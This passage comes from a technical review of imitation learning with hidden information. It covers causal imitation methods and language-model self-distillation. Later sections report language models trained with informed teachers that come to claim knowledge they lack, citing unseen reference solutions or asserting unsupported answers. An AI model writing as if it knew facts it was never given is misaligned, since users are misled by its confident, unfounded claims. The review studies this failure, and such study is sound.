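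ALFWorld is the clearest case of a hidden θ. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes the games as partially observable, since the player often has to open drawers and cabinets to find an object. *ScienceWorld* (2022) notes that most researchers treat such text worlds as partially observed. But the length of the demonstrations suggests that ALFWorld's demonstrator did not have to search. Going straight to each object takes four commands for the simplest tasks and eight for the longest, or about 20,700 commands for the 3,553 training games. The demonstrations contain 21,031 steps, so if they cover all of these games, the demonstrator hardly ever looked in the wrong place.

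An agent that learns from such recordings may treat its own walk to the desk as evidence that the book is there. But it sees what is on the desk as soon as it arrives, so a false belief usually lasts only one step. It still has no example of what to do when the desk is empty.

In one part of BFCLv3, the user leaves out a necessary detail and the agent should ask for it. This comes closest to testing whether an agent acts without information it needs. World modelling raised the two smaller models' scores from 6.7% to 12.0% and from 9.3% to 14.7%, but the largest model's score stayed at 10.7%. Self-reflection helped the smallest model most, raising its score to 14.7%, but lowered the largest model's score to 6.7%.

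The way the data were collected also limits what a model can learn from them about θ. The agent tried its alternatives at points that the demonstrator had reached, so the earlier actions in each history were still informed ones. In the bandit, suppose the demonstrator pulls arm 3 without success and the learner then pulls it again. The second pull succeeds with probability 0.417, which lies between the deluded prediction of 0.625 and 0.288, the correct probability for a learner that made both pulls itself.

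Leaving out the demonstrator's action would add another bias. In the prize-or-frog problem, an informed demonstrator picks the prize, so the alternative is always the frog. Zhang and colleagues put the demonstrator's action back in, but this restores the right frequencies only if the agent tries every possible action at each step, as it did on TravelPlanner. In both methods, the agent still ends up learning the demonstrator's actions following the demonstrator's history.

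Self-reflection can teach an agent to claim knowledge it doesn't have. In one published training example, a customer gives her name and postcode, and the correct action is to look up her account. The explanation the agent learns to write before the lookup already contains the account number that the lookup will return.

*Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) also used ALFWorld, but it let the agent play whole games and had a teacher correct the ones the agent failed. The teacher was a stronger language model that was given the objects' locations and told not to reveal them. On unseen games, the agent's success rate rose from 65.7% to 91.0% after one round. With a model of the same size and a similar starting point of 63.3%, Zhang and colleagues reached 78.1% with world modelling and 72.7% with self-reflection. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap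 to the labels, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts. Success also depended on how much the teacher used its extra knowledge. The rate was 73.1% with minimal use, 91% with intermediate use, and 5.2% when the teacher used it freely.

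## Can the hidden information be inferred without asking the demonstrator?

Vuorio and colleagues combine the learner's own rollouts with stored recordings of an informed demonstrator. The learner first learns from its rollouts how the effects of actions reveal θ. It then estimates θ for each recording and clones the demonstrator given that estimate. The learner never has to question the demonstrator, but it needs access to the environment during training.

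### Learning to recognise θ from its effects

The method uses three networks. An encoder reads a trajectory and outputs a belief about θ. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state, the action and a value of θ. A policy predicts the demonstrator's action from the state and a value of θ. Nobody supplies the true θ, so training produces a numerical code for it, written θ̂. The procedure runs as follows:

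1. The environment draws a new θ, and the learner acts without seeing it.
2. The encoder and the dynamics model train together on the resulting trajectory, so that the encoder's belief helps to predict each next state.
3. The encoder reads each stored demonstration and estimates θ̂ for it.
4. The policy trains by behavioural cloning on the demonstrator's actions, with θ̂ as an extra input.
5. In use, the learner draws a θ̂ from its current belief, acts as the policy predicts for that θ̂, observes the result, updates the belief and repeats.

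Training repeats the first four steps, using the current policy to explore. Another exploration policy would work if it tried a wide enough variety of actions and had no access to θ.

Step 2 is a form of variational inference, which fits an approximate belief by optimisation instead of calculating it exactly. At each time step, training maximises

E[ log p(s′ | s, a, θ̂) ] − β · KL( new belief ‖ previous belief ),

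where s′ is the next state and β is a constant. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second discourages changes of belief that don't improve them.

The factor P(a | θ) never enters the encoder's belief because of who chose the actions in step 1. For a given θ, the probability of an exploration trajectory is

Π π(a | s) · Π P(s′ | s, a, θ),

where Π multiplies over the time steps and π is the exploration policy. As in the proof for counterfactual teaching, the first product doesn't contain θ and drops out, which leaves the interventional belief. If the encoder trained on demonstrations, the first product would be Π P(a | s, θ), and the encoder would learn to use it. The encoder does read the actions, since it has to know which arm paid, but nothing in its training data links the choice of arm to θ.

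In the five-armed bandit, a well-trained encoder therefore lowers its belief in arm 3 after a failed pull, and the probability of pulling that arm again at step 5 is the interventional value, 0.138.

The encoder also ignores the demonstrator's choices in the demonstrations, although they are good evidence there. This does little harm if the demonstrations are long. From the payouts alone, the odds of the right arm over any one other arm grow by a factor of about 1.5 per pull on average, so 100 pulls are more than enough to identify it. But if each demonstration were a single pull, the estimates would be so poor that the clone would pull the arm it thought best only 27% of the time, compared with 60% for the demonstrator. The method therefore needs demonstrations whose recorded effects reveal θ.

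It also needs θ to stay fixed within a trajectory, and the next state to depend only on the current state, the action and θ. Vuorio and colleagues point out that a hidden road condition may apply to only one stretch of a drive. A belief formed on one stretch could then be wrong on the next. Counterfactual teaching doesn't need the assumption about the next state.

### Tests on the bandit and three control tasks

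On the bandit, with 100 pulls per episode, the trained networks closely matched the exact interventional policy on both the demonstrator's trajectories and their own. They needed the exploration data and more training steps than plain cloning.

Vuorio and colleagues then tried three simulated control tasks:

- In LunarLander, θ determines whether the controls for the left and right engines are swapped. A random action replaces the chosen one 15% of the time.
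- In HalfCheetah, θ is again the target speed, but the signal that tells the learner whether it is too fast or too slow is random 20% of the time.
- In Ant, θ is the position of a goal. The learner sees a noisy reading of its direction and distance.

On all three tasks, a cloned network with memory did much worse than the same kind of network trained with θ as an input. DAgger quickly came close to the network given θ. The new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, Ant, without asking the demonstrator anything. Vuorio and colleagues suggest that an Ant learner often sets off in the wrong direction, and that DAgger's labels help it recover. Because DAgger labels the learner's own trajectories, it also corrects compounding error, which the new method doesn't address.

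For these tasks, they changed step 4 so that the policy trained on the encoder's belief at each moment instead of its estimate from the whole demonstration. This improved the results but weakened the theoretical argument. After a demonstrator pulls arm 3 without reward, the encoder correctly lowers its belief in arm 3, but the demonstrator still pulls arm 3 next in 26.7% of recordings. A policy trained to predict the next action from the current belief can learn this deluded probability of 26.7%. Training on the estimate from the whole demonstration avoids this when the demonstration is long, because the estimate is then close to the true θ.

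The HalfCheetah results also cast doubt on an earlier experiment. Vuorio and colleagues found that cloning did as well as DAgger when the speed signal was reliable, whereas Swamy and colleagues had found a clear advantage for DAgger on a similar task. Vuorio and colleagues suggest that the earlier clone may have had too few recordings, in which case it did worse because of ordinary covariate shift, not self-delusion. They added the noise to the signal so that the task would test self-delusion.

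### Matching behaviour through a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning also combines recordings with rollouts. It looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, then trains the learner to maximise that reward. In theory this can work when θ is hidden, because the learner trains on the consequences of its own actions.

The best-known adversarial version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. Vuorio and colleagues gave GAIL four times as much data per update as the other methods. On LunarLander, GAIL beat plain cloning but not their own method, and on HalfCheetah and Ant it did worse than plain cloning.

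It failed on the bandit for a more basic reason. The demonstrator there deliberately mixes its choices, and maximising a reward doesn't reproduce that behaviour, because for any fixed reward function some deterministic policy does at least as well as any other. On the other tasks, the difficulty is more likely to be unstable training, since the reward keeps changing while the learner tries to maximise it.

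Tagor and colleagues found a similar weakness in their maze tasks, even when GAIL received only causally safe inputs. It reached 84.6% of the demonstrator's success rate in the medium maze, 13.1% in the large one and 0% with the humanoid body. In the large maze it learned to navigate only about the first two thirds of the route, because too few of its attempts reached the end. Two other forms of inverse reinforcement learning averaged about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate. One gives every recorded step a reward of 1 and every step of the learner's own a reward of 0, and reuses old attempts for training. GAIL's poor results therefore don't show that inverse reinforcement learning fails in general, although the mazes tested the effect of a misleading sensor, not self-delusion.

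### Recordings that reveal their own θ

If the learner can't explore at all, it needs stronger assumptions. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone are enough if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, θ stays fixed within each, and every action occurs infinitely often in every state.

Under these conditions, each recording fully describes one θ. A designer can count how often each action leads to each next state, and how often the demonstrator chooses each action. To choose an action after its own history, the learner weights each recording by how well that recording's counts predict the effects of the learner's past actions, ignoring how well they predict the actions themselves. It then uses those weights to average the demonstrator's action frequencies across recordings.

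In the bandit, arm 3 is the best arm in a fifth of the recordings. It fails 25% of the time in those and 75% of the time in the rest. After one failed pull of arm 3, weighting the recordings by these rates gives the interventional belief that arm 3 is best, 0.077. The splicing problem disappears because every recording shows how arm 3 performs under that recording's θ.

The proof fails if the demonstrator leaves some actions out. If it always pulls the best arm, every recording shows one arm paying 75% of the time and contains nothing about the other four. The same recordings could come from a world in which all five arms pay 75% of the time and the demonstrator has a favourite. A failed pull is a reason to switch arms in the first world but not in the second. A few exploratory pulls would distinguish the two worlds, but more of these recordings wouldn't, however many there were. Tasks that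 end after one attempt, such as landing a spacecraft, don't meet the condition either. If θ changes partway through a recording, the counts combine data from two situations.

Vuorio and colleagues also outline a practical version. One encoder takes whole demonstrations, including the actions, as input and is trained together with a dynamics model and a policy. The dynamics model then generates artificial trajectories, with actions chosen without θ, for training a second encoder. The second encoder has the right training data only if the dynamics model is accurate for actions that the demonstrator rarely took.

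### When the causal graph is known

A different approach is to use a causal graph of the task to determine in advance whether imitation can succeed. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a car that learns from drone footage of a motorway. The drivers could see the tail light of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show. In their numerical example, a driver who sees the light always earns a reward of 1. The light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the footage shows, so every policy that relies only on the footage, including a perfect clone, earns 0.5 on average.

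One test deletes the arrows that leave the action in the graph, then looks for a set of variables, all visible to the learner, that makes the action independent of the reward in the altered graph. If such a set exists, cloning the demonstrator from exactly those variables earns the demonstrator's average reward. If none exists, the graph alone can't guarantee a match, although it is sometimes still possible to find a matching policy using the exact frequencies in the recordings.

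The prize-or-frog problem fails the test because θ links the action to the outcome and the learner sees nothing before it acts. This result is correct, since an uninformed learner can't match a demonstrator who always finds the prize. But when a problem fails, the test provides no alternative. The interventional policy can still learn from the effects of its actions, although it isn't guaranteed to match the demonstrator from the start.

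With several actions in a row, the test can identify which parts of the past to ignore. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) checks each action on the assumption that the learner will also choose all the later ones. Suppose a demonstrator who knows a secret digit writes it on a card, and later copies it from the card into a lock. Before the demonstrator uses the lock, a screen also shows the digit. The card and the screen always agree in the recordings, so a clone could learn to copy either. But a learner that doesn't know the digit writes a random one on its card, so copying the card would be self-delusion. The test selects the screen and excludes the card. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* says that the later action then "ignores the mistakes" of the earlier one. If the screen lights up only after the learner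 has used the lock, the test correctly reports that imitation is impossible.

Kumor and colleagues also generated 10,000 random worlds for each of several graphs. On a graph where a later action can make up for an uninformed earlier one, the learner's average reward differed from the demonstrator's by 0.04% when it used the selected variables and by 0.26% when it used all visible variables. A bad choice of variables therefore reduced the reward only slightly in a typical random world, though it can halve the reward in a world built to exploit it.

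All of this depends on having the right graph, which *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls a strong assumption. If the designer of the car leaves out the arrow from the tail light to the reward, the footage passes the test for cloning, and the car earns 0.5. Trials under the original conditions may not expose this kind of mistake. In the mazes of Tagor and colleagues, learners that used the misleading compass did as well in training as learners that ignored it, and sometimes appeared to do better. The learners that used the compass failed only when the wind changed.

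The full calculation is impractical for tasks of a thousand steps, so Tagor and colleagues analyse a short window and apply the result throughout. This is valid under the further assumption that hidden influences reach back only a limited number of steps. A θ that affects every action and outcome in an episode, as in the bandit, violates that assumption.

### Instrumental variables and noise that nobody sees

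Some hidden causes affect the recorded actions without the demonstrator's knowledge. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot flying a small drone in a persistent wind. The wind changes both the drone's position and its recorded heading, so a clone may learn to reproduce the resulting swerves.

Suppose the pilot always tries to steer back by half the drone's distance from the course. A gust u moves the drone from distance z to s = z + u and also adds u to the next recorded correction, which becomes −s/2 + u. If z and u are independent and have the same distribution, centered on zero, the average gust at a given s is s/2. The average recorded correction at that s is therefore −s/2 + s/2 = 0, so the clone learns not to steer back.

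An instrumental variable separates the pilot's intention from the gust. It must be independent of the noise, be related to the current state, and affect the action only through that state. The earlier position z meets all three conditions. Among recordings with the same z, the gusts average zero, the average position is z, and the average correction is −z/2. Steering back by half the distance is the linear rule that fits these averages. In general, the method is to find a policy whose errors average zero for every history up to k steps ago, where k is large enough for the noise to have died away.

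If the gusts last longer than k steps, the earlier position already reflects them, so they no longer average out and the bias returns. A larger k makes this less likely, but it also makes the estimate less precise, because a position from long ago predicts the current one poorly. The noise also has to add to the action. Otherwise, the data generally give only upper and lower limits on the right policy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, say that data generally can't confirm the value of k, and that their method doesn't suit most healthcare problems, where noise is rarely additive. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, propose a test for valid instruments when the noise lasts several steps.

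Shao and colleagues extend the method to tasks that also have a θ that the demonstrator can see. Their example is airline pricing, where the staff know about seasonal demand (θ) but not about the cost changes that also move the final price (noise). This work is part of the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*. They split the average recorded action after a history h into two parts:

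E[a | h] = E[demonstrator's intended action | h] + E[noise | h].

The instrument removes the second part. The first is still an average over θ given the history, computed as if the demonstrator had chosen the past actions. Instrumental variables therefore correct for noise but not for self-delusion. The bandit has no noise to remove, so the method would have the same target as plain cloning, a probability of 0.267 for arm 3 after one failure.

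Even if the policy fits the data perfectly, their bound on lost reward includes a term for how poorly θ can be inferred from the history, and this term grows with the square of the task's length.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each. On ticket pricing, cloning from the full history did little better than acting at random. Removing the noise but ignoring the history did better, and their full method did best. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer and had nearly vanished at k = 20. They did not compare it with a learner that treats its past actions as interventions, so self-delusion could account for part of the remaining gap to the demonstrator, along with the unavoidable disadvantage of not knowing θ.

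## What happens when a language model with extra information teaches itself?

Counterfactual teaching needs a demonstrator who knows θ and can respond at every step of the learner's attempt. For a language model, a copy of the same model can be that demonstrator if its prompt contains the information the learner lacks. Since January 2026, several research groups have trained models this way, mostly on mathematics and programming. They did so to get more feedback on each attempt than a single mark of right or wrong, not to remove self-delusion, but their experiments are the largest tests so far of an informed teacher that labels a language model's own text.

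### One model in two roles

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The training data are mathematics problems with written solutions. The student, which is the model being trained, receives only the problem and writes an attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Its prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher reads the student's attempt and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position, without writing any text itself.

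Write x for the problem, θ for the reference solution and y_<n for the tokens that the student wrote before position n. For an attempt of N tokens, the loss is

loss = (1/N) · Σ_n KL( p_teacher(· | x, θ, y_<n) ‖ p_student(· | x, y_<n) ).

With the teacher's probabilities in first place, this divergence is the forward KL. Putting the student's first gives the reverse KL.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback on the student's attempt instead of a reference solution. Its method, SDPO, gives the teacher an error message from running the student's code, or another attempt at the same question that succeeded. In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student writes a correct function, and the feedback is to leave out n. The teacher then lowers the probability of the few tokens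 that make the range include n, and leaves most of the answer alone. The paper defines SDPO's loss as the reverse KL, but its experiments use a symmetric blend of the two KL directions.

Zhao and colleagues compare this kind of training to DAgger. Counterfactual teaching is a closer match, though this is an inference from the two procedures, not a claim in their paper. In both, an informed teacher labels a history that an uninformed learner produced, and no gradient passes through the learner's sampled actions. The OPSD teacher gives probabilities instead of naming one action, but this makes no difference on average, because the forward KL and the expected log loss differ only by a constant that the student cannot affect. The tasks differ in that a bandit gives a reward after every pull, while a mathematics problem gives no feedback as the student works, so the student can find out about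 θ only by reasoning.

### An average of informed teachers

Suppose a student has written "so the answer is" and may continue with "12", "15" or "wait". Among the problems that look like this one to the student, the reference solution gives 12 for two thirds and 15 for one third.

| Probability of the next token | "12" | "15" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
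| Teacher whose reference gives 12 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Teacher whose reference gives 15 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Student that minimises the forward KL | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Student that minimises the reverse KL | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The forward KL is smallest at the ordinary average of the teachers, weighted by how likely each θ is. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the average loss at each position splits into two parts:

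average loss = KL( average teacher ‖ student ) + I( next token ; θ | x, y_<n ).

The second part is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the reference solution, which is 0.58 in the example. This is the same floor as in the tiger problem. The average is the interventional policy, as in counterfactual teaching, because the student wrote y_<n without seeing θ.

The reverse KL has a different minimum, found by multiplying the teachers' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the result. The more certain the teachers are, the more this favours the majority. If each teacher gave its own answer a probability of 99.98%, the reverse target for "12" would rise to 95%, while the forward target would stay at two thirds. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the field, gives the usual description of this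 difference, which is that the forward KL makes a student cover all the options and the reverse KL makes it settle on one.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two losses on a contest with 30 problems, where their smallest model started at 36.7%. With the forward KL, it scored 43.9% after 50 training steps and 41.1% after 100, compared with 37.5% and 35.0% with the reverse KL. The forward KL, which leads to the interventional policy, did better, but a single small contest isn't enough to show that it did better for this reason.

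Neither method matches these targets exactly. OPSD caps how much any one token can add to the loss, because stylistic words such as "wait" would otherwise outweigh the mathematics. SDPO departs further from the theory because its feedback depends on the student's whole attempt, whereas a reference solution exists before the student writes anything. Even at an early token, the SDPO teacher therefore has some information about what the student wrote later. The proof for counterfactual teaching assumes that θ is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover this case.

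A student can reach the correct average and still do worse than it did before training. Suppose that writing "wait" leads to a check that finds the right answer 90% of the time. The student in the table is right 64% of the time before training, 56% at the forward target, and 62% at the reverse target. It would be right 90% of the time if it always checked, but a teacher who can see the answer has no reason to check. This is another case of the imitation gap, in which hesitating is the action that gathers information.

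### The first hundred steps

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, and tested them on three mathematics contests. They compared OPSD with training the models to imitate written solutions and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards each attempt based only on its final answer.

| Average accuracy (%) | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
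|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Imitation of written solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| OPSD after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The gain for the smallest model is large and has been reproduced. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, reimplemented the method and raised the same model's score from 36.3% to 41.6% on five contests. For the two larger models, the advantage over GRPO depends on picking OPSD's best checkpoint. Robert and Qader warn against drawing strong conclusions from such margins, since one problem in a contest of thirty changes the score by more than three percentage points.

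SDPO gives the method its best results. On recent programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. When they instead had the informed teacher write its own answers and trained a student to imitate the correct ones, the student scored 42.7%. This is close to a direct comparison between training on recordings of an informed demonstrator and training on labels for the learner's own attempts, and the labels did better. Freezing the teacher also gave 48.8%, so the teacher's improvement during training doesn't explain the difference. Compounding error might explain it, because labels on the student's own text correct that too.

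Their students also became more accurate than the initial teacher, even when the teacher stayed frozen. When the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, the best accuracy rose only a little further, to 49.3% or 50.6% depending on the method. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

Hübotter and colleagues see the loss of hesitation as a benefit. On science questions and tool use, their students wrote answers less than a third as long as those from GRPO and were more accurate overall. In one example, the GRPO model writes "Wait" 25 times, repeats a calculation four times and chooses the wrong option, while the SDPO model answers correctly in a seventh of the length. Much of the text that disappeared was clearly filler. But in the published excerpt of the short answer, the SDPO model justifies the right option as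 "a reasonable estimate" for a molecule of that polarity, and on a question with four options, a confident guess can earn the same mark as a sound derivation.

### Decline and the privilege illusion

Longer training often reverses the gains. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy under OPSD peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, their model referred more and more often to a solution it had never seen. In one attempt, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, which contradicted its own calculation, and started again. For comparison, they trained a student with a larger teacher that saw only the problem. The divergence between teacher and student fell steadily in that run. Under OPSD, it soon levelled off near its starting value, as the mutual-information term predicts.

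Yang and colleagues explain the false references by noise in training. Each example pulls the student towards its own reference solution. These pulls cancel on average, but not necessarily within each batch, so the student may begin to memorise which solution goes with which problem. There may also be a simpler cause. Every teacher's prompt contains a reference solution, so every teacher gives some probability to mentioning it, and so does their average. By matching that average, a student could learn to cite an unseen solution without memorising anything.

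Robert and Qader report that accuracy fell by up to 17%, relative to its starting level, in a study by Kaur and colleagues of five models that reason at length before answering. The same extra information helped models that don't reason at length. Putting a full worked solution in the teacher's prompt gave the best results when the student's answers had to be short, but did harm when they could be long. Giving the teacher only the final answer barely changed the student's performance. In *CEPO* (2026), both OPSD and SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

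Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, call this failure the privilege illusion. The gap between teacher and student is partly skill, which the student can learn, and partly information, which the student lacks and can only imitate having. A self-deluded model treats its own words as evidence about θ, whereas a model under the privilege illusion writes as if it had been told θ. Counterfactual teaching corrects self-delusion but can produce the privilege illusion, because the learner imitates a writer who knew θ.

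To separate the effects of skill and information, Yu and colleagues used a larger model as the teacher and gave hints to the teacher only, to the student only, or to both. When only one model had hints, the student did slightly better at first than in distillation without hints, but then it got worse and its answers became much less varied. When both models had hints, the student didn't decline, but it improved less than it did without hints. A student that sees hints during training learns to use them, but it won't have them later.

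Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control for self-distillation in *DAPD*. They counted wrong claims, in which a student asserts an answer without support and builds a derivation around it. During OPSD training, wrong claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 53.2%, averaged over five sizes of Qwen3. In one case, the student failed to derive a length, then wrote that it recalled the answer was "likely 36/7", which is wrong.

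The control used the same teacher but changed the student's prompt. While predicting each token, the student had its own finished attempt in its prompt where the teacher had the reference solution. Late in training, this version made 45% fewer wrong claims than OPSD, and its accuracy was 6.2 points higher.

Wu and colleagues conclude that unequal information causes the illusion. The control supports this, but it also changed which behaviour the training affected. It mainly trained the model's responses to prompts that contain a finished attempt. Users don't supply finished attempts, so the control may have preserved ordinary behaviour partly by barely training it. Adding 6.2 points to 53.2% gives almost exactly the starting accuracy, which is consistent with this. The wrong claims are also too rare to explain the decline. An extra 24 per 10,000 answers could lower accuracy by at most about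 a quarter of a point, but accuracy fell by more than six points. Most of the decline must have come from less visible changes, such as checks that the student no longer made.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models benefit more. In tests by Wu and colleagues, OPSD's gain over the untrained model shrank from 5.2 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.4 at 4 billion and at most 0.3 between 8 and 32 billion. Hübotter and colleagues found the opposite for SDPO, whose lead over GRPO grew with model size up to 8 billion parameters. The two studies used different tasks, baselines and kinds of extra information, so both trends may be real. A larger model makes better use of feedback on its code, but has more good reasoning habits to lose when its teacher can skip the reasoning.

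### How much the reference solution contributes

OPSD's early gains may not come from showing the teacher the solution at all. Qwen3 models have a switch that makes them write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues turned it on for the teacher and off for the student's attempts, so the two differed in this setting as well as in the information they had.

Qiu and Agarwal tested these differences separately. During training, they kept the teacher's reasoning mode on and the student's off, and varied only whether the teacher saw the solution. When they tested the students with reasoning off, those whose teachers had not seen the solution scored higher after 100 steps, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at the three model sizes. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. When they tested the students with reasoning on, the differences were small, and neither group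 consistently scored higher. When teacher and student both used the reasoning mode in training, they differed only in that the teacher saw the solution. In that case, the smallest student's score rose from 36.3% to 37.8% after 20 steps and fell to 33.8% after 100.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, reached a similar result with 5,319 problems and six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to a full record of somebody's reasoning. Their small Qwen3 model gained 1.8 points on new problems when its teacher was given no solution, and 1.7 when the teacher was given the answer to a different problem. A polished solution raised the gain to 3.1, but the extra 1.3 points were not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In a second model family, the full record added 2 points at the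 halfway mark. When the students trained on long passages of their own reasoning instead of short answers, the same solutions led to losses in both families.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that one teacher improved its students even on problems the teacher always failed, while another didn't help even on problems it always solved. The paper attributes the benefit to the pattern of the teacher's uncertainty, meaning where in a text its next-token predictions are confident and where they are not. If this is right, showing a teacher the solution distorts the pattern the student needs to copy.

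The reference solution does help the teacher solve more problems. Qiu and Agarwal collected problems that the model had failed in all twelve attempts. The teacher solved 41% to 64% of them, depending on its size, when it had the solution in its prompt, and at most 3% when it didn't. It also did better when continuing a student's attempt that already contained an error, reaching a valid solution 75% to 89% of the time with the reference and 49% to 66% without it.

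But the same teacher was poor at detecting errors. When asked whether an attempt was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, even though it had the solution. Its token probabilities were not much more informative, because in most settings they differed from the student's about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones.

The theory of counterfactual teaching leaves out this weakness. In the bandit, the learner's pulls do not influence a demonstrator who knows the best arm. A language model may take a student's mistake as a reason to continue in the same direction, because it learned from text whose writers mostly believed what they had written. The recovery rates suggest that knowing the solution reduces this tendency without removing it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found the same difficulty with a stronger teacher that had no extra information. Once an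 attempt contained an error, a student that moved closer to its teacher's probabilities did not become more accurate.

Qiu and Agarwal also tried to teach corrections directly by training students to follow marked errors with repairs that had passed a check. The students learned to predict the repairs, but on new problems they recovered from errors less often than students trained with ordinary OPSD. The pilot used only 20 to 25 test problems, which the untrained model already answered correctly about 90% of the time.

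### Information the student could work out for itself

When θ is the same in every episode, the average of the informed teachers is the informed teacher, and the mutual information is zero. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* that self-distillation works in this case. For example, a model can learn to follow a system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, even after the prompt is removed. They also found that self-distillation failed on mathematics, where each problem has its own solution.

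For cases between these, Robert and Qader borrow from robotics the rule that extra information helps if the student could work it out in use, and harms if the student would have to assume it. They rank a plan, a hint or an error message as safer than a full solution or a bare answer, but say published results only partly support this ranking. In one of those results, Yu and colleagues gave several kinds of information to a larger teacher. On a general-knowledge test, students scored 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5% when it had the final answer, and 71.3% when it had hints about the steps without the working. Robert and Qader also cite a self-distillation experiment by Kara and Ersoy, in which the teacher saw a critique that repeated the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. These students scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher saw the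 reference solution.

The rule is harder to apply than the ranking suggests. A student with enough skill and time could work out a reference solution from the problem, so whether the solution counts as hidden depends on the student. Feedback is not always safe either. A careful programmer can foresee a division by zero, but in the example of the function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, nothing in the question indicated that n should be left out. A student trained on that correction learns to give a wrong answer to the question as asked, unless most people who ask it do want n excluded.

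Several remedies keep the informed teacher but limit its influence. Purified OPSD shows a second copy of the model the solution without the problem, uses it to estimate which of the teacher's preferences come from the solution alone, and discounts those preferences. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests with the reasoning mode on throughout, models trained this way ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while those trained with standard OPSD ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. This is the best evidence that a reference solution can help a student over a longer run. Yang and colleagues use the correctness of the final answer to decide whether a token becomes more or less likely, and use the teacher only to set the size of the change. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher as well, so that following it also raises the student's reward.

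Almost all of this work concerns single answers, in which nothing responds to the student before it finishes. Tasks with several turns are closer to the bandit, because a tool's reply can show that a guess was wrong. Wu and colleagues tested one such task, in which a 4-billion-parameter model makes a series of calls to software tools. The model scored 61.4% before training, and 61.3% after training with OPSD, 61.8% with SDPO and 61.9% with their own method. With one training run for each method, these scores are too close to tell apart. They also measure only how well the model used the tools, not whether it had treated its own guesses as facts before a reply contradicted them.

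## Does reinforcement learning supply the interventions by accident?

Developers routinely finish training a language model with reinforcement learning to improve performance, not to remove self-delusion. But the model generates its own actions during this training, and nobody needs to know θ. Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training often removes delusions, although they left its effect on language models to future work.

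### The argument for yes

The argument has three premises:

1. The model chooses the actions in its training data, and it chooses them without knowing θ.
2. The world produces the outcomes, which depend on the real θ and not on whatever the model has inferred from its own behaviour.
3. Actions that rest on false beliefs earn less reward, so training makes them rarer.

All three hold in the five-armed bandit. Suppose a deluded model has pulled arm 3 without success and has one pull left. It returns to arm 3 in 26.7% of its rollouts. A second pull of arm 3 succeeds 28.8% of the time, and a pull of any other arm succeeds 36.5% of the time. Most algorithms train on each action in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward. The average here is 0.345, so arm 3 has an advantage of −0.056 and each other arm has one of +0.021. Training therefore makes the model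 less likely to return to arm 3. The factor P(a | θ) does not affect this, because the rewards came from real pulls.

### Schulman's argument about made-up facts

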